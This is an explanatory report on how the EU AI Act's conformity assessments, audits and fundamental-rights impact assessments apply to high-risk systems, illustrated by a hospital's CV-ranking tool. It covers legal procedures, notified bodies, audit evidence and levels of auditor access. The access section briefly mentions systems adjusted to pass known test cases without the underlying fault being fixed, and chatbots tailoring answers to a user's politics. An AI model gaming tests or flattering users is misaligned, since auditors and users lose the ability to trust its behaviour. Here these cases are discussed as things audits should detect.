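# Independent audits and fundamental-rights impact assessments of high-risk AI systems

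## What are conformity assessments, audits and fundamental-rights impact assessments?

Conformity assessments, audits and fundamental-rights impact assessments are ways of checking AI systems that could harm people's safety, livelihoods or rights. A conformity assessment shows whether a system meets a set of legal requirements. An audit systematically examines a system or an organisation against stated criteria and reaches a conclusion that others can rely on. A fundamental-rights impact assessment, or FRIA, sets out how one organisation's use of a system may affect people's rights. The European Union's AI Act, a regulation in force since August 2024, requires conformity assessments for systems it classes as high-risk, and FRIAs from some of the organisations that use those systems.

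Suppose a public hospital receives several thousand job applications a year, for posts from surgeon to cleaner, and buys a tool from a software company to help sort them. The tool compares each applicant's CV with the job description and with other employers' past hiring records, gives the applicant a score from 0 to 100, and produces a ranked list for each vacancy. The hospital's recruiters may invite anyone on the list to interview, but they seldom read past the thirtieth name. Before the company first puts the tool on the market in January 2028, the company must show that the tool meets the AI Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and security. Before the hospital starts using the tool, it must assess how that use will affect applicants' rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination.

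### The parties

Under the Act, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the online text of the Act's definitions, defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name or trademark, whether or not they charge for it. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. One organisation can be both. If the hospital's IT department had built the ranking tool for in-house use, the hospital would have to carry out both checks.

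Two kinds of outside organisation also check AI systems. A notified body is a conformity assessment organisation that a state has designated to examine systems before they go on sale. A market surveillance authority is a public authority that checks systems already on the market and can order their correction or withdrawal. The hospital must send the results of its FRIA to this authority.

### What makes a system high-risk

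A system can qualify as high-risk under Annex I or Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's *Article 6* page has the exact wording.

Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices and toys. An AI system is high-risk by this route if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and the product must be assessed by an outside body before it goes on sale. Software that sets the radiation dose in one of the hospital's scanners would probably qualify. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work at Germany's accreditation body, argue that the outside-assessment requirement ties the high-risk label to older product laws and so takes too little account of the risks specific to AI.

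In July 2026 the EU narrowed this route. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and hereafter called the 2026 amendment, treats a component as having a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger to people or property. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or non-safety quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. The amendment also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where the Act's requirements do not apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

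Annex III lists high-risk uses of AI in eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. The hospital's tool is covered by this list. The European Commission's *Employment* guidance gives the example of a tool that ranks candidates for recruiters. The Commission classes it as high-risk, even though recruiters can override it, because its scores are a primary input to their decision. A system with a listed use is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The Commission's example is software that schedules interviews. The exception does not apply to systems that profile people. A provider who relies on it must document its reasoning before the system goes on sale and register the system in an EU database.

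### Audits, evaluations and certificates

People who work in quality management sort audits by who does the auditing. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself. For example, the software company could have its own staff check the ranking tool. In a second-party audit, a customer examines a supplier or hires someone to do so. The hospital could send a consultant to the company before signing the contract. In a third-party audit, the examiner is independent of both. A separate body could examine the tool for the benefit of any buyer.

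The AI Act follows this usage, describing notified bodies as third parties although the provider is their client. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised this contractual tie. Some writers on AI auditing therefore call any auditor under contract to the company a second party, and keep "third party" for researchers, journalists and others with no contract. A claim that a system has passed a "third-party audit" is hard to interpret without knowing which definition the speaker uses.

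Conformity assessments also differ in who performs them. Under internal control, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so it is a first-party assessment. The Act prescribes this procedure for most Annex III systems, including the hospital's tool.

An audit also covers more than a model evaluation. In an evaluation, someone runs the model on a set of inputs and measures the output, such as the share of qualified nurses whom the tool places in the top thirty. Judging whether that share is acceptable requires comparing it with a criterion. An auditor may use many such measurements as evidence, along with documents, interviews and records of how the company handles complaints. An evaluation of the model alone would not reveal, for example, that nobody at the company reads the error reports.

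A certificate is the document a body issues after a successful assessment, and it is only as reliable as that assessment. A buyer has to ask which version of the system the assessors examined, for what purpose, and against which requirements. Buyers need to be even more careful with the CE marking, which also appears on toys and kettles. The provider uses it to indicate that the system conforms to the law. The hospital's ranking tool will carry the marking even if no outsider has examined it.

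### Where the two checks come from

The conformity assessment comes from EU product-safety law. In 2008 the EU adopted the New Legislative Framework, a common template for laws on products as different as toys and lifts. Jacobs and colleagues describe its two main parts. A regulation sets up a system in which private bodies verify that products meet the rules, and one public accreditation body in each country assesses and monitors those private bodies. A decision supplies standard definitions, standard duties for manufacturers and eight assessment procedures, lettered A to H, which differ in how far an outside body takes part. Lawmakers pick from these when they write a new product law. The Commission built the AI Act on the same template so that the maker of a medical device containing AI would not have to go through two separate assessments.

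Impact assessments have a different origin, in environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act, signed in 1970, requires federal agencies to describe the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. The European Community adopted a similar rule in 1985, and the idea later spread to privacy and human rights. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) traces the FRIA to privacy and human rights impact assessments.

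Companies have used human rights impact assessments for projects such as mines, and the United Nations' 2011 principles on business and human rights helped to establish the practice. Mantelero notes that companies have mostly carried out these assessments after trouble had started, and were then free to ignore the recommendations. The fundamental-rights impact assessment (FRIA), by contrast, is legally required before first use, and in Mantelero's reading the deployer must act on its findings.

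The other is the data protection impact assessment, or DPIA, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires before risky processing of personal data. The hospital will handle thousands of CVs with software that scores people, so it will probably have to do a DPIA as well as a FRIA. Both assessments are done in advance, focus on rights, need expert judgement, and need to be repeated when circumstances change. They differ in scope, since the FRIA covers every fundamental right the system may affect.

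During the drafting of the AI Act, some argued that the FRIA was superfluous because a DPIA is already meant to consider people's rights and freedoms in general. Mantelero responds that, in practice, organisations writing DPIAs give rights other than data protection minimal attention. They also tend to force questions about, say, discrimination into data-protection categories, which hides the reasoning. The European Parliament won the argument, and the FRIA went into the Act. Under the 2026 amendment, a deployer may refer to its DPIA in the FRIA, or copy the relevant parts, instead of writing the same thing twice.

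The two traditions differ on whether benefits can offset risks. Product-safety law allows some risk to remain in a useful product and requires the provider to reduce it to an acceptable level. Mantelero argues that fundamental rights do not allow this kind of trade. On this view, a hospital may not justify discrimination against job applicants by the money it saves on recruitment. It may restrict a right only where the restriction is necessary and proportionate, usually to protect another right or a legitimate public interest. The Act's article on FRIAs does not mention acceptable risk, which supports this reading, although no court has yet had the chance to confirm it.

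### Why neither check is enough alone

Under the Act, the provider's risk management must cover risks to fundamental rights as well as safety, but the provider doesn't know the setting in which each deployer will use the system. The software company can test whether its tool ranks women below men across a large sample of CVs, but it has no way of knowing that this hospital recruits many nurses who trained abroad, whose diplomas have unfamiliar names, or that the recruiters stop reading at the thirtieth line. A modest scoring error could shut those nurses out, even though it would do little damage at an employer who reads every application.

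Mantelero notes that the law requires the provider to deal only with risks that it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information for users. Yet a system that works as designed may still do harm in combination with its surroundings. In one of Mantelero's examples, a health-screening system performs correctly but gives more false results because its data come from poor diagnostic instruments, a problem that no change to the AI system would fix. Mantelero also doubts that a technical standard could ever capture the effect on rights, because that effect varies with the technology, the context and the people concerned.

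The Act's drafters involved deployers because deployers know most about how they will use a system in practice and whom it will affect, and can therefore spot risks that nobody foresaw during development. The drafters gave this reason in *Recital 93*, one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya has reproduced online.

The hospital has the opposite problem. It knows its applicants and recruiters, but it sees only the tool's scores and manual. It cannot inspect the hiring records the company used to build the tool, or work out why a foreign diploma lowers an applicant's score by eleven points. According to the *Recital 72* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act's transparency rules are meant to address the "opacity and complexity" of certain systems and help deployers meet their own obligations. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page adds that a deployer's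 FRIA should draw on the information in the provider's instructions for use.

So the quality of the hospital's assessment depends in part on what the company chooses to write down. Mantelero considers this the weak point in the design, because several articles vaguely support disclosure but none clearly obliges the provider to share its own analysis of the effects on rights. Under the 2026 amendment, a company that sells an AI system has a stronger duty to another company that turns the system into a high-risk one. The seller must supply documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. It owes this duty only to other providers, so a deployer such as the hospital doesn't benefit directly.

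Every provider of a high-risk system has to consider fundamental rights, but only some deployers do. The European Commission's *Article 27* text places the deployers' duty on public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. The Parliament had wanted it to cover nearly all Annex III uses. A supermarket chain that bought the same ranking tool would not have to carry out an FRIA, though it would probably still need a DPIA.

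### When the duties begin

The rules for Annex III systems, such as the hospital's tool, apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products (Annex I) apply from 2 August 2028. The 2026 amendment postponed the original dates of 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 by sixteen and twelve months respectively. The FRIA duty applies from 2 December 2027 because it covers only Annex III systems.

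The European Union said the delay was due to both the technical standards and the national authorities being late. The standards matter because a provider who follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law once the EU has cited that standard in its Official Journal. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first of the standards, on providers' quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the others. As of December 2026, no provider or deployer has had to complete either check under the Act, so most of the evidence on how such checks work has to come from other laws and industries.

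The Act does not apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly. A model counts as on the market once the provider has sold its first unit. If the software company had sold a single copy of its ranking tool in November 2027, the hospital could buy the same model in 2028 even if it had never had a conformity assessment, and would not have to do an FRIA. This exemption ends on 2 August 2030 if the tool counts as intended for public authorities, but has no end date if it is intended only for private employers.

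## When must a high-risk AI system be checked by an outside body?

Providers can sell most Annex III systems without having an outside body examine them. Article 43 of the AI Act assigns an assessment procedure to each kind of high-risk system, and only some of these procedures involve a notified body. This table shows the results under the current wording, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43* page presents next to the text it replaced.

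| Kind of system | Procedure | Outside body |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric system whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | Internal control or notified-body assessment, as the provider prefers | Optional |
| Any other biometric system | Notified-body assessment | Required |
| Other Annex III uses, such as hiring, credit, welfare and policing | Internal control | None |
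| Products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | The procedure in the product's own law, with the AI Act's requirements added | Usually required, sometimes optional |
| Products in Section B of Annex I, such as cars, aircraft and machinery | Future rules in the product's own law | Depends on that law |

### Biometric systems

The biometric category covers remote identification, sorting people into groups by their biometric data, and emotion recognition. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains the definitions. Remote identification means recognising people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a reference database. Software that let the hospital's entrance cameras pick out people banned from the building would fall into this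 category.

The maker of that software may use internal control only if it has applied the relevant harmonised standards in full, or else common specifications, which are technical rules the Commission can adopt as a substitute. A company must go to a notified body if it has applied only part of a standard or if no standard exists. If the EU has published a standard with a restriction, the notified body examines only the restricted part. The reasoning seems to be that a company can check itself against a detailed benchmark, but someone else should judge when there isn't one.

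The company may normally choose any notified body. But if the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

### Hiring, credit, policing and other listed uses

The hospital's ranking tool is an employment system, so the software company must use internal control. The company checks that its quality management system, the written policies and procedures by which it designs, tests and monitors its products, meets the Act's requirements. It then compares the tool's technical documentation with the requirements for high-risk systems, and confirms that it developed the tool, and plans to monitor it, as the documentation describes. Nobody outside the company has to see any of this before the first sale.

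A company selling a hiring tool can assess the tool itself whether or not standards exist, but a company selling face-recognition software needs an outside check if there is no standard to follow.

The software company could not obtain a notified body's certificate under the Act even if it wanted one. When a state designates a notified body, it has to specify the body's field of work with codes from a list that the 2026 amendment added to the Act. The list has eleven codes for types of regulated product, three for biometric systems, and none for hiring, credit or policing. The company could still hire a private auditor, and a careful buyer might ask it to, but that audit would not count as the legal assessment.

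Article 43 allows the Commission to extend notified-body assessment to any of the other Annex III uses without a new law. The Commission must first consider how well internal control has protected people and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Parliament or the Council can block the decision within three months, or six if either extends the period.

A system that has passed its assessment needs a new one after a substantial modification. This means a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Suppose the software company retrains its tool every quarter on new hiring records. If it described the retraining and the expected changes in performance in its original documentation, the updated tool needs no new assessment. If it marketed the tool for choosing which staff to make redundant, it would have to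 assess the tool again.

### AI in regulated products

A different procedure applies to the software that sets the radiation dose in the hospital's scanner, because the scanner is a medical device. Its manufacturer follows the procedure in the EU's medical devices law, which involves a notified body for devices of this risk level. That body must also check that the software meets the AI Act's requirements.

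The 2026 amendment broadened this assessment. Under the original Act, the assessor had to examine the AI system's technical documentation but looked at the quality management system only if the product's own law required it. Now the quality management system must always be assessed, and the AI Act's rules on later surveillance of that system also apply to products.

Some product laws, such as those on toys, let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards. The amendment keeps this option for products containing high-risk AI, provided the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all of the AI Act's requirements for the system. Under the amendment, including high-risk AI in a product does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to use a third party. The amendment does not specify who would then assess the quality management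 system, although the provisions it refers to give that task to a notified body.

The option also made it unclear which AI systems were high-risk. A product's AI is high-risk only if the product must undergo outside assessment, so a toymaker who could avoid that assessment might claim that the toy's AI was not high-risk. Jacobs and colleagues argued against this reading because the Act's condition about AI standards would then never apply. The amended wording supports them, since it treats such products as high-risk while allowing the manufacturer to choose the procedure. However, it excludes products that need outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as the use of radio spectrum.

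A system can also be a regulated product and have a use listed in Annex III. Software that ranks emergency patients by urgency, for example, may be both a medical device and an Annex III system. The provider must now follow the product procedure, which for such software will often require assessment by a notified body, whereas Annex III alone would have required internal control.

### Systems under the AI Office

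The AI Office is the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models, such as large language models. Under the 2026 amendment, it also supervises many systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, along with systems that belong to a very large online platform or search engine.

If one of these systems needs outside assessment, the provider applies to the Commission, which must assign the work to a notified body. The body acts on the Commission's behalf, and the Commission can withdraw the task immediately if the body does it badly. This appears to let the Commission choose the assessor, although the provider still pays it directly. Regulated products are mostly outside the AI Office's remit, so the arrangement will mainly affect biometric systems, such as an emotion-recognition tool that a model developer builds on its own model. A hiring tool from the same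 developer would still go through internal control.

### From application to certificate

If the maker of the hospital's entrance cameras has to use a notified body, it follows the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII* text. The company files one application for its quality management system and another for the technical documentation of the camera software. With each, it must declare that it has not lodged the same application with another body, which prevents it from seeking several assessments at once and keeping the most favourable.

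The notified body first assesses the company's quality management system. The company must list every AI system it develops under that quality management system, supply the documentation for each, and describe how it keeps its procedures effective. One of those procedures must cover post-market monitoring, which means collecting and reviewing experience from actual use. The body then decides whether the quality management system meets the Act's requirements and sends the company its decision, with reasons.

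The notified body then examines the camera software. It may ask for further evidence or tests, and if it finds the company's own tests unsatisfactory, it must carry out adequate ones itself. It can also get access to the data sets and, as a last resort, to the model. Small and mid-sized companies may supply their documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

If the system meets the requirements, the body issues a certificate that identifies the system, states the conclusions and lists any conditions. Otherwise, the body refuses and gives detailed reasons. If the training data did not meet the requirements, the company must retrain the system before applying again.

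Article 44 of the Act limits a certificate to four years for an Annex III system and five for an Annex I product. The body can renew it under the same limits, after a new assessment each time.

In the meantime the company must report any planned change that could affect the software's compliance or its purpose. The body decides whether the change needs a full assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. It also audits the quality management system periodically. For these audits it may visit the places where the company designs and tests its software, and it can test the certified system again. Annex VII does not specify how often the audits take place, so either yearly audits or audits every three years would be consistent with the text.

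If the body finds that the software no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate, unless the company corrects the fault by the body's deadline. The body must give reasons for its decision, and the company must be able to appeal. Article 44 does not specify who hears the appeal.

European standards bodies are drafting a standard for the assessment procedure. According to VDE, a German engineering and standards association, the draft divides an assessment into phases with checkpoints and lists the kinds of evidence needed for each requirement. Until the standard is ready, two notified bodies could follow the same annex and ask for quite different evidence.

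Internal control does not require later audits. Jacobs and colleagues point out that under this procedure the provider has to assess its quality management system only once. The software company must keep monitoring its hiring tool after the sale, but no outside assessor will check whether it does.

### Missing standards and notified bodies

In October 2026, the European Parliament's research service still listed only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI as published. That standard, on quality management, covers how a provider organises its work. It does not specify how accurate a system should be, what training data to use or how people should oversee the results.

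One standard is not enough to let a biometric provider use internal control, or to let a toymaker avoid outside assessment. If the other standards are still missing on 2 December 2027, every new biometric system will need assessment by a notified body, unless the Commission has adopted common specifications by then. Late standards create more work for notified bodies, which are also behind schedule.

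A state must set up a notifying authority before it can designate any notified bodies. According to the *Notification* page of the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, the authority verifies that an assessment body meets the law's requirements and then notifies the Commission and the other member states. The body may assess systems under the Act only after that notification. States were due to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, but *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. It is unclear how many notified bodies states have designated since then.

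The amendment tries to speed up designation in two ways. First, many of the likely candidates already assess products such as medical devices or lifts. Where the product law provides for it, they can now submit one application and undergo one assessment for both that law and the AI Act. Second, a body that works under several product laws has to apply only once for designation under the AI Act. Applicants must still show that they understand the technology, because the designation codes also cover eight types of AI, from rule-based expert systems to AI agents. Long experience of scanners, for example, would not guarantee a body's designation for image-recognition software.

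The other measure is temporary. It lets notified bodies for products assess the AI in those products before being designated under the AI Act, if their existing designation process covered certain of the Act's requirements on independence and competence. These bodies must apply for the new designation by 28 January 2028.

An explanatory recital in the amendment describes this interim power as lasting eighteen months from 27 July 2026. On that reading, it would expire six months before 2 August 2028, when the AI rules for products begin to apply and manufacturers are first obliged to have an assessment. However, the binding text mentions only the deadline for applying, so a body that applied in time could argue that it may continue until the authority decides. If authorities disagree, a familiar assessor could have no clear right to examine a manufacturer's AI in the summer of 2028.

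### Are product procedures suited to AI?

Jacobs and colleagues think the Act relies too heavily on procedures designed for other purposes. They matched every assessment procedure in the Annex I product laws to the products for which a manufacturer may use it. The procedures for boats, for example, depend on the boat's size and on whether the assessment covers construction, noise or exhaust. Most of these laws predate the AI Act, and their drafters did not consider that a safety component might be an AI system.

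The standard EU procedure most like the AI Act's own notified-body assessment is available for very few products. Many manufacturers can instead have an assessor examine a sample or a single unit without auditing the company. This works well enough for a steel pressure vessel, which will behave much the same next year as it does today. But an AI system may change as it learns, and even a fixed one may behave in ways that an inspection would not predict. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that an assessor needs to know how the company handles unexpected behaviour, and to return later to check whether it does so in practice.

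The 2026 amendment meets much of this objection by adding the assessment and surveillance of quality management systems. It also requires examination of the technical documentation. Jacobs and colleagues had found that the Commission's draft dropped the rules on this examination when it added the quality-system assessment, so manufacturers of some products could have passed without anyone examining the AI system itself.

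The amendment did not resolve Jacobs and colleagues' objection to how the Act classifies products. EU law exempts most custom-made medical devices from outside assessment, including some in the highest risk class. For example, a company might make software for one particular patient to inform treatment decisions, where an error could be fatal. Because the medical devices law does not require a notified body to assess this software, the AI Act does not treat it as high-risk. The software is therefore also exempt from the Act's requirements on data, accuracy and human oversight. They believe that lawmakers did not intend this.

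Jacobs and colleagues analyse legal texts, so their work shows what the law permits, not how often harm results. They acknowledge that medical devices law protects patients from faulty custom-made devices in other ways. They work for a body that accredits outside assessors, although they write in a personal capacity. The exemption for custom-made devices is still hard to defend, because the AI Act is supposed to deal with risks that the older product laws overlook.

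The amendment may also make the Act rely more on product laws. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must identify cases where a product law already protects people as well as the AI Act does, and may then limit the Act's requirements for those products. The Commission is not allowed to reduce the overall level of protection, but whether protection is maintained will depend on how it compares a rule written for lifts or pressure equipment with one written for AI.

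### Why most providers assess themselves

In Recital 125 of the Act, lawmakers defended self-assessment by saying that professional certifiers were experienced in product safety, while systems such as hiring tools pose different kinds of risk. They therefore limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". When the Commission proposed the law in 2021, it also argued that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop, and that strong enforcement after sale could make up for the lack of an outside check beforehand.

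This argument has some merit. A body that has spent thirty years testing lifts has no special ability to judge whether a ranking tool treats foreign-trained nurses unfairly, and its certificate might reassure buyers without good reason. Compulsory outside assessment would also have delayed every new system in eight areas of use, because only a handful of bodies were qualified to do it.

But the rule itself may prolong the shortage of expertise. The Commission must consider the capacity of notified bodies before it extends outside assessment to hiring or credit, yet those bodies have little reason to train people for work they cannot yet be designated to do. Only the Commission can change this, for example by announcing well in advance which use it will add next.

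After a system is sold, the market surveillance authority can order its correction or withdrawal. The 2026 amendment also lets equality bodies and other public authorities that protect fundamental rights obtain the system's documentation through the market surveillance authority, if they need it for their work. But someone has to suspect a problem first, and an applicant whom the hospital's tool ranked 140th will usually know only that they weren't invited.

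### Other jurisdictions

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, encourages outside assessment without requiring it. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI must make an effort to obtain verification or certification beforehand, and public bodies must give priority to certified products when choosing such systems. Colorado's AI law, as first passed in 2024, required companies that use high-risk systems to write their own impact assessments every year and gave outside auditors no role. New York City is stricter about hiring. An employer there would probably need an independent bias audit from the past year before using the hospital's ranking tool.

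## What should an audit examine, and what access does it need?

An audit of a high-risk AI system should cover the software, its data, the people who use it and the provider's procedures, because the AI Act sets requirements for all of them. Articles 9 to 15 deal with the system, and Article 17 with the provider's quality management. The Act rarely specifies what evidence would prove compliance, so whoever checks has to decide what to ask for and what would count as failure. If the hospital will buy the ranking tool only after a private auditor examines it, for example, the auditor has to make those decisions.

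### Risk management and data

Article 9 requires the software company to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The auditor would ask for the company's list of risks, with the date of each entry, the action that followed, and the name of the person who accepted any remaining risk. The list would count against the company if nobody had updated it since launch or if it omitted a predictable risk, such as recruiters reading only the top of a ranking. The company must also test the tool against measures and thresholds set in advance. If dated records show that it chose a threshold after seeing the results, it has not met this requirement, even if the threshold seems reasonable.

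Under Article 10, the data used to train and test the tool must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The company must also state what it assumes the data measure. This may be the most important point for a ranking tool, because past hiring records show whom employers chose rather than who would have done the job well. The auditor would ask what evidence connects the two.

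The auditor should also compare a sample of records with the originals and check that the data suit the places where customers will use the tool. A product for hospitals that recruit abroad would fail this check if its training data contained almost no foreign nursing diplomas, unless the company had found and addressed the gap. The company must also look for bias, usually by comparing results between groups of people.

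### Documentation and logs

The technical documentation required by Article 11 must describe the tool's purpose, version, design choices, training data, tests and later changes. Test reports must be dated and signed. An auditor can try to disprove statements in the documentation. If the provider claims that the tool does not use applicants' addresses, the auditor can change the address on a hundred CVs and see whether any score changes. Documentation that describes last year's version fails, even if it was accurate when written.

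Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically. The auditor might choose twenty of last month's applicants at random and ask the company for each applicant's CV as the software read it, the score, and the version of the tool that calculated it. If the company can't tell which version produced a score, it will struggle to investigate a complaint about that score. The Act prescribes the contents of logs in detail only for remote biometric identification, such as the hospital's entrance cameras. Those logs must show when the system ran, which database it searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result.

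A provider must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months may be too short for a hiring tool if rejected applicants have longer than that to bring a claim.

### Instructions and human oversight

Article 13 requires that the hospital receive instructions stating the tool's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, and how to interpret the output. The auditor could check the instructions by giving them to a recruiter who has never used the tool and asking what a score of 72 means. If the recruiter wrongly thinks it means the applicant has a 72% chance of succeeding in the job, the instructions have failed to explain the output.

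Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the tool's limits, avoid trusting it automatically, and override it. To test whether recruiters can do this, an auditor can plant strong candidates near the bottom of several practice lists and count how many recruiters find them. Reading the manual will not show this. An interface that hides everyone below the thirtieth name would clearly fail. Logs also help, but a month without overrides could mean either that the rankings were good or that nobody questioned them.

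### Accuracy and quality management

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but sets no figure. The company must declare the level it has achieved and the measure it used. An auditor can test that declaration with CVs the company has never seen, for example by comparing the tool's rankings with those of experienced recruiters who read the same CVs without seeing the scores. The tool would fail if its result were well below the declared level, or if a score changed when the auditor saved the same CV in another file format. Security needs separate tests, in which someone tries to manipulate the system.

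If the company keeps training the tool on new hiring records, the auditor should ask how many of those hiring decisions the tool influenced. A tool that learns from its own recommendations can reinforce an early mistake. The Act requires providers of systems that keep learning after sale to address these feedback loops.

Quality management under Article 17 covers thirteen aspects of the company's work, from design control and data management to incident reporting and staff responsibilities. An auditor will probably get the best evidence by following a real event from start to finish. For example, the auditor could take the last customer complaint about a wrong score and find out who received it, whether an engineer investigated, and whether the list of risks changed as a result. Even a well-written procedure fails if the staff who should follow it cannot describe it. A small company may have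 simpler arrangements but must protect people to the same degree.

Auditors would normally take detailed criteria from standards. For quality management, they can now use EN 18286, the harmonised standard that CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July. It became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. In February, the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation, reported that the draft had drawn 1,288 comments and failed to win enough votes from national members.

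The same newsletter lists separate drafts on risk management, bias, data quality, logging, transparency and human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. The risk-management draft went out for formal comment only in May 2026. In the meantime, an auditor has to choose criteria for these subjects and state them in the report. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI, does not replace these criteria. It may show that a company is well organised, but ETUC notes that the standards bodies do not intend the standard to give a presumption of compliance with the Act.

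### Why documents and model tests are not enough

Suppose the documentation states that the tool agrees with expert recruiters 90% of the time. The arithmetic is correct and nobody has lied, but half of the test CVs were also in the training data, so the tool was in effect tested on answers it had been trained on. An auditor who only read the report would miss this. To find it, someone has to compare the training and test data or run a new test.

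The European network of accreditation bodies seems to have recognised the problem. According to Jacobs and colleagues, it recommends that notified bodies working under Annex VII, the Act's outside-assessment procedure, meet the standard for certifying products rather than the one for auditing management systems. A body accredited only to audit management systems would not have shown that it could assess the technology.

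Testing the model alone has the opposite weakness, because it can miss faults in the rest of the system. The ranking model may work perfectly on clean text, while the software that extracts text from PDFs drops the right-hand column of every two-column CV. If a nurse's qualifications are in that column, they never reach the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for examining one part of a system correctly but drawing a wrong conclusion about the whole.

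Such failures can be deadly in aviation. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) attributes the crashes mainly to control software that Boeing had updated without adequate review and to pilots who had not learned to counter its errors. Aircraft makers have had audits of how parts work together since the 1960s, and Davis and colleagues wanted to know whether anything similar existed for AI.

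A review of 4,259 documents on AI auditing, mostly from academic databases searched in November 2024, found 58 that looked beyond the model to connections between a system's own parts, between a system and the people or organisation around it, or between several AI systems. About a third of the 58 concerned healthcare. Hiring was the next most common area, with seven documents (12.1%).

The results suggest that few people have carried out such audits. Almost two-thirds of the 58 documents proposed or discussed a method rather than applying an existing one. Nearly three-quarters relied on internal auditing, only a quarter discussed involving outside suppliers, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Even in this selected group, some did not distinguish the model from the whole system. One audit of software for recognising melanoma, a skin cancer, measured only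 the model's performance but presented the result as a finding about the system.

Davis and colleagues may have missed recent or unpublished commercial work because their search ended in 2024, left out standards and covered only documents in English. Their figures describe the literature and don't measure how many companies carry out such audits privately. Still, a buyer should not assume that an "AI audit" included the PDF reader or the recruiters.

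### Levels of access

What an auditor can find depends on what the company lets them see. The most widely used terms for levels of access come from software testing. With black-box access, the auditor can send inputs to the system and study the outputs. White-box access lets the auditor examine the model itself, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the calculations it performs on each input. Grey-box access lies between the two. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) added "outside-the-box" access, which covers the material around the model, such as training data, source code, documentation and the company's own test results.

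An auditor who could only query the ranking tool could still submit thousands of CVs and compare the scores. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it produces direct evidence about the specific system, works for any type of model, and shows how the system would behave in practice. It also carries fewer risks for the company than deeper access.

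Casper and colleagues argue that queries are useful but not enough for a rigorous audit. An AI system has too many possible inputs to test them all, so the result depends on which ones the auditor chooses. A company that knows the test cases can adjust the answers to those cases without fixing the underlying fault. It is also hard to tell from queries which part of a system caused an error. If two-column CVs score badly, the auditor would not know whether the PDF reader or the model was at fault.

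With deeper access, an auditor can use training data and internal test reports to identify likely problems. Access to the model's internal calculations lets the auditor use them to search for inputs that cause failures, which is usually much faster than guessing. It can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a chatbot changes its answers to suit a user's politics. If nothing in the model's internal state reveals the user's politics, the chatbot is unlikely to be tailoring its answers to them. An auditor could look for applicants' sex inside the ranking model in the same way. Finding it would prove less than not finding it, because the model might hold the information without using it to calculate scores.

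Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024, when outside auditors of leading models were mostly limited to querying them. Much of their evidence concerns image and language models, and they acknowledged that methods for interpreting a model's internals were imperfect. An auditor of a hiring tool would probably learn more from the training data and the recruiters' working habits than from the model's weights. Access to documents, data and staff is therefore easier to justify than access to the model's internals in every audit.

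### What a notified body may demand

Annex VII gives notified bodies access in stages. In the amended text published by Osborne Clarke, point 4.3 entitles the body to full access to the training, validation and testing data where relevant, but only as far as its task requires. The provider may grant this access remotely, with security safeguards. Point 4.4 covers further evidence and tests.

Under point 4.5, the body may demand access to the trained model and its parameters only if it needs this access to assess compliance, has exhausted all other reasonable means and found them insufficient, and gives reasons for its request. Intellectual property and trade secret laws still apply.

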